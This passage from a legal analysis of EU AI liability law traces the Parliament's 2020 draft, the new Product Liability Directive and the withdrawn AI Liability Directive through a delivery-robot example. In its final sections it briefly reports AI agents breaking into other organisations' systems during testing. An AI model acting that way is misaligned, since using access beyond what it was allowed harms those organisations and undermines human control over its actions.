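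The Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months and could have amended it, subject to objection by the Parliament or the Council. Amendments would have taken effect six months after adoption. A system would have qualified for the list if it had a significant potential to cause harm that is random and "goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, later criticised the experts' distinction between high-risk and low-risk applications as a possible source of legal uncertainty. An exhaustive list reduces the uncertainty for a court, which need only look the system up, but the Commission would still have had to apply the vague test to decide what to list.

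If the courier robot were not on the list, Article 8 would apply. The firm would be presumed to be at fault unless it proved that it had chosen a suitable robot, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed every update. Alternatively, it could prove that the robot had started without its knowledge despite all reasonable precautions. Recital 18 makes the first defence easier. A firm that bought a certified robot would be presumed to have chosen carefully, and similar presumptions apply to regular monitoring and installing updates. A well-organised firm could therefore avoid paying anything for an unexplained accident. The builder would still have to give the pedestrians information to help them identify who was liable.

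Antunes (2020), in *Civil Liability Applicable to Artificial Intelligence*, examines whether this division between strict liability and presumed fault fits the resolution's assumptions. It may not, because the Parliament justified new rules mainly by the opacity of AI, and a system can be just as opaque when it is not especially dangerous. One could answer that presumed fault deals with opacity, while strict liability is for exceptional danger. This works when the firm has been careless and cannot prove otherwise, but it does not help a pedestrian whom an unlisted robot seriously injures despite the firm's care.

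Members tried to deal with such cases in paragraph 21. A system that the Commission had not yet assessed would be subject to strict liability if it caused repeated incidents with serious harm, and a later decision to list it would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. But as *AI and Civil Liability* points out, the draft regulation contains no such rule, and paragraph 21 does not settle who decides or whether two incidents are enough. Article 8 instead makes every unlisted system subject to fault-based liability. If the courier robot had injured several people before it hit the two pedestrians, the pedestrians would have had a strict liability claim under paragraph 21 but not under the draft regulation.

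## What EU law adopted and rejected, 2022 to 2026

The Commission answered the Parliament's 2020 request on 28 September 2022 with two proposed directives. The Parliament and the Council adopted one, the new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. The other, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it never became law. Neither proposal made operators strictly liable or required them to carry insurance. The proposals fulfilled von der Leyen's pledge to answer the Parliament with a legislative act, but they did not follow the law the Parliament had drafted.

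### Easier proof instead of strict liability

A pedestrian who sues the courier firm for carelessness has to prove that the firm's mistake caused what the robot did, and that what the robot did caused her injury. The second is easy to prove if the robot ran into her, but the first is much harder because it involves the robot's software.

Under Article 4 of the proposal, the court would have presumed the first link if the pedestrian proved that the firm had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent that kind of harm, and that the robot's behaviour had injured her. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the robot. The firm could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that its mistake could not have caused the accident.

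Suppose the instructions restricted the robot to wide pavements, and the firm sent it down a narrow one, where it hit her. The presumption would have spared her from having to explain how the narrow pavement led the software to steer into her. It would not have applied if the firm's only fault had been failing to register the robot with an authority, since registration is unlikely to affect the steering.

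Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence if the claimant presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. High-risk systems were those listed in the AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems, which was then still a draft. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty. That breach could then have supported the presumption in Article 4, so a firm that withheld its maintenance logs might have lost on both points.

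None of this would have helped the two pedestrians if the firm had used the robot as instructed and handed over every log. A court could presume a causal link only once fault was established, and nobody can show fault in the running example. The Parliament's 2020 draft would have given more help even to people injured by ordinary AI systems, because it presumed that the operator was at fault.

### Why the Commission put off strict liability

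The Commission described rebuttable presumptions in its explanatory memorandum as the least interventionist tool. It rejected even a general reversal of the burden of proof, because greater liability for companies might slow innovation and the use of AI. It also thought the products most likely to justify strict liability, those that could threaten the life, health or property of the public at large, were not yet widely available.

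The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compares three options. The first would ease the burden of proof. The second would also introduce strict liability for certain uses of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance. The third, which the Commission chose, would ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability later.

The Commission considered a narrower form of strict liability than the Parliament's, covering only professional operators and only a list of highly autonomous products and services that exposed the public to serious risks. It thought autonomous drones and vehicles might qualify. It did not say whether delivery robots would, though it gave them as an example of AI likely to challenge the existing rules. Victims could also have claimed directly from the operator's insurer, which the Parliament's draft did not provide for.

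Cost does not seem to have been the decisive objection to strict liability. The European Commission estimated that strict liability with compulsory insurance, together with easier proof, would add 12.4 to 37.6 million euros a year to liability premiums across the EU, compared with 5.4 to 16.1 million for easier proof alone. The upper estimates differ by 21.5 million euros a year for the whole EU, and an economic study for the Commission found that savings from clearer and more uniform rules would outweigh the compliance costs.

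In the public consultation, businesses objected less to strict liability if the rules were the same in every EU country. Of 84 business respondents, 59 opposed rules that let each country go further, while 35 opposed fully uniform ones. Of the 88 citizens who answered, 68 favoured uniform strict liability.

The Commission's main reason was uncertainty. It did not know whether victims would still go unpaid once proof became easier, or exactly which technologies to list. Insurers told it they lacked accident data, and it knew of no court case in which the problem had arisen. These are fair reasons for caution about a list, although the first is weaker than it looks. The Commission could have seen without accident data that easier proof of causation would not help anyone injured by a robot whose operator had done nothing wrong.

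It also raised the concern that similar machines would be treated differently. A pedestrian hit by a remotely steered delivery robot might have to prove fault, while one hit by an autonomous robot would not. One could answer that the remotely steered robot has a driver whose conduct a court can examine.

Article 5 of the proposal would have required the Commission to report, five years after the deadline for national legislation, on whether insurance and strict liability for operators were appropriate, and to propose a law if it saw fit. Governments would have had two years to legislate, so the report would have been due seven years after the directive entered into force. If it had done so at the start of 2025, the report would have been due in early 2032, more than eleven years after the Parliament's resolution.

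### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union did pass *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which keeps the basic rule of 1985 but changes much of what made that rule difficult to use against robot makers.

Article 4 defines software as a product, which settles a question that was open in 2017. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions counts as a component, so the service's provider can also be liable. When courts decide whether a product is defective, Article 7 requires them to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale.

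A producer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But Article 11 removes this defence if software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update caused the defect and was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself, or if it authorises or consents to another company's updates. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect now also fails if the defect became discoverable while the manufacturer still had control.

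The burden of proof remains on the claimant, but Articles 9 and 10 lighten it. If the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

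There is no longer any ceiling on compensation, because Article 15 forbids member states to limit a producer's liability to the injured person.

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until they do, an injured person generally cannot rely on it against a private company. The original text applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives that date. The old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a robot that went on sale that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December".

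### The two pedestrians under the new rules

Which rules apply now depends on when the robot went on the market. If the builder sold it in November 2026, the 1985 rules apply even if the robot injures the pedestrians in 2030, and the pedestrians face the same difficulties as in 2017.

If the robot went on the market after 8 December 2026, the pedestrians have a much better claim against the builder. They can ask for the robot's logs and design documents. If the robot swerved into them on a clear pavement, they can argue that this was an obvious malfunction and that the court should presume a defect. If the cause is less obvious, they can argue that a defect is likely but the software is too complex for them to prove it. The builder can no longer blame the other company's updates if the builder agreed to them. If the claim succeeds, the builder owes the pedestrians the full 3 million euros.

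If the courier firm instead arranged the updates without the builder's consent, the builder may still have its defence. The pedestrians can then sue the company that made the updates as the manufacturer of defective software. If both the builder and that company are liable, the pedestrians can claim the whole sum from either, as under the 1985 directive.

The courier firm is normally outside the directive. Article 8 makes manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain liable, but not a business that merely uses the product, such as a firm that buys a finished robot and sends it out with parcels. The firm would count as a manufacturer if it developed the robot for its own use, presented itself as the maker by putting its name on the robot, or substantially modified the robot outside the builder's control and then put it into service.

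This gap matters most when the robot is not defective. Suppose the builder shows that the robot met every safety rule and braked as quickly as anyone was entitled to expect, but that the firm had sent it along a street full of Christmas shoppers. The builder owes nothing. The pedestrians must sue the firm under national law, and in a country that relies on fault they must prove that its decision was careless. Under the Parliament's 2020 regime, if the robot had been on the list, the firm would have had to pay whether or not it was careless. A pedestrian in France can still sue the firm as the robot's keeper, because the new directive does not affect claims based on grounds other than a defect.

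The pedestrians also still depend on the builder being able to pay, because the European Union did not make insurance compulsory. Article 8 allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims whom nobody else can pay, but does not require them to.

### How the AI Liability Directive failed

The Parliament and the Council suspended work on the AI Liability Directive until they had agreed on the AI Act. The Commission's staff then adapted the proposal to the act's final wording, and the Council of the European Union's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) reproduces the adapted text. By then the Legal Affairs Committee, with Voss again as rapporteur, had asked the Parliament's research service for an impact study of its own.

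The study, published on 19 September 2024, criticised the Commission for not sufficiently analysing the policy options, according to *Tackling AI liability*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the researchers wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. They also recommended turning the proposal into a regulation on software liability in general. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* gives discrimination as an example of harm that the product liability rules did not cover.

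These recommendations would have brought the proposal closer to what the Parliament had asked for in 2020, but they would also have made it more ambitious when many members doubted it was needed at all. Voss defended the proposal mainly as a way to bring 27 national liability laws closer together. But he was willing to consider dropping it if it brought no added value for businesses, consumers or member states, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

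In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. The stated reason was a lack of agreement, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm. A week or so later the Parliament's Internal Market Committee split between right and left over the text. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reports that the committee's rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, rejected all of it. In its opinion of May 2025 the committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it.

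The withdrawal became official in October 2025. Some members wanted to sue the Commission over it, but the Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

The withdrawal left fault-based claims to national law. It also ended two parts of the proposal, the promised review of strict liability for operators and the programme for collecting data on AI incidents. The Commission must evaluate the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2030, but the directive does not require it to consider operators.

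### New calls for liability rules

Between the announcement and the official withdrawal, the Parliament published another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability: A European Perspective* (July 2025), by Andrea Bertolini, who had written its 2020 study on the same subject. He found the current rules inadequate for AI that is complex, opaque and autonomous, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, he concluded that neither it nor the withdrawn proposal dealt sufficiently with high-risk AI, and he still called for a separate strict liability regime for such systems.

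The case of the robot among the Christmas shoppers supports his conclusion, since making a defect easier to prove does not help a victim when there is no defect. Bertolini's regime would use the AI Act's definition of high-risk systems, which would avoid the problem of the Parliament's empty annex. But the AI Act's list serves a different purpose and includes software for screening job applicants, which can treat people unfairly but does not physically injure them. A legislature that wanted to protect passers-by would probably choose a different list.

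Members of the European Parliament raised liability again on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate on the global governance of AI. The debate followed a series of reported incidents in which AI agents had got into other organisations' systems during testing. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. She said AI companies should be treated like the manufacturer of a phone charger, which has to pay if the charger explodes.

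Her comparison is a little unfair to the new directive, under which a company that sells defective AI software will be liable for injuries much as the maker of a charger is. She has a stronger point about testing. The directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and it allows only human beings to claim compensation. If an AI agent breaks into a business's systems during a test, the business therefore has no claim under the directive and must rely on national law. The withdrawn proposal covered businesses as well as individuals, so it might have helped if the business could establish fault.

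Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, thought the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on another planet. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) recounts that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had likewise said at a summit in Dublin that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

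Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, disagreed. He pointed out that its fines can punish a company without compensating anybody (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The European Commission had made much the same point in 2022, writing that the safety rules did not provide for compensating the injured person. The AI Act can still help victims indirectly, because a court may presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules.

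Voss now wanted liability requirements to be part of an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His plan also included compulsory testing before AI systems enter the market and a duty to report incidents.

Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal for the Commission. Soares reports him as saying that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", and had not expected the Parliament and the Council to agree soon. This only partly explains the withdrawal, because Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had been interested in continuing work on the proposal, and the Parliament's own Internal Market Committee had asked for its rejection.
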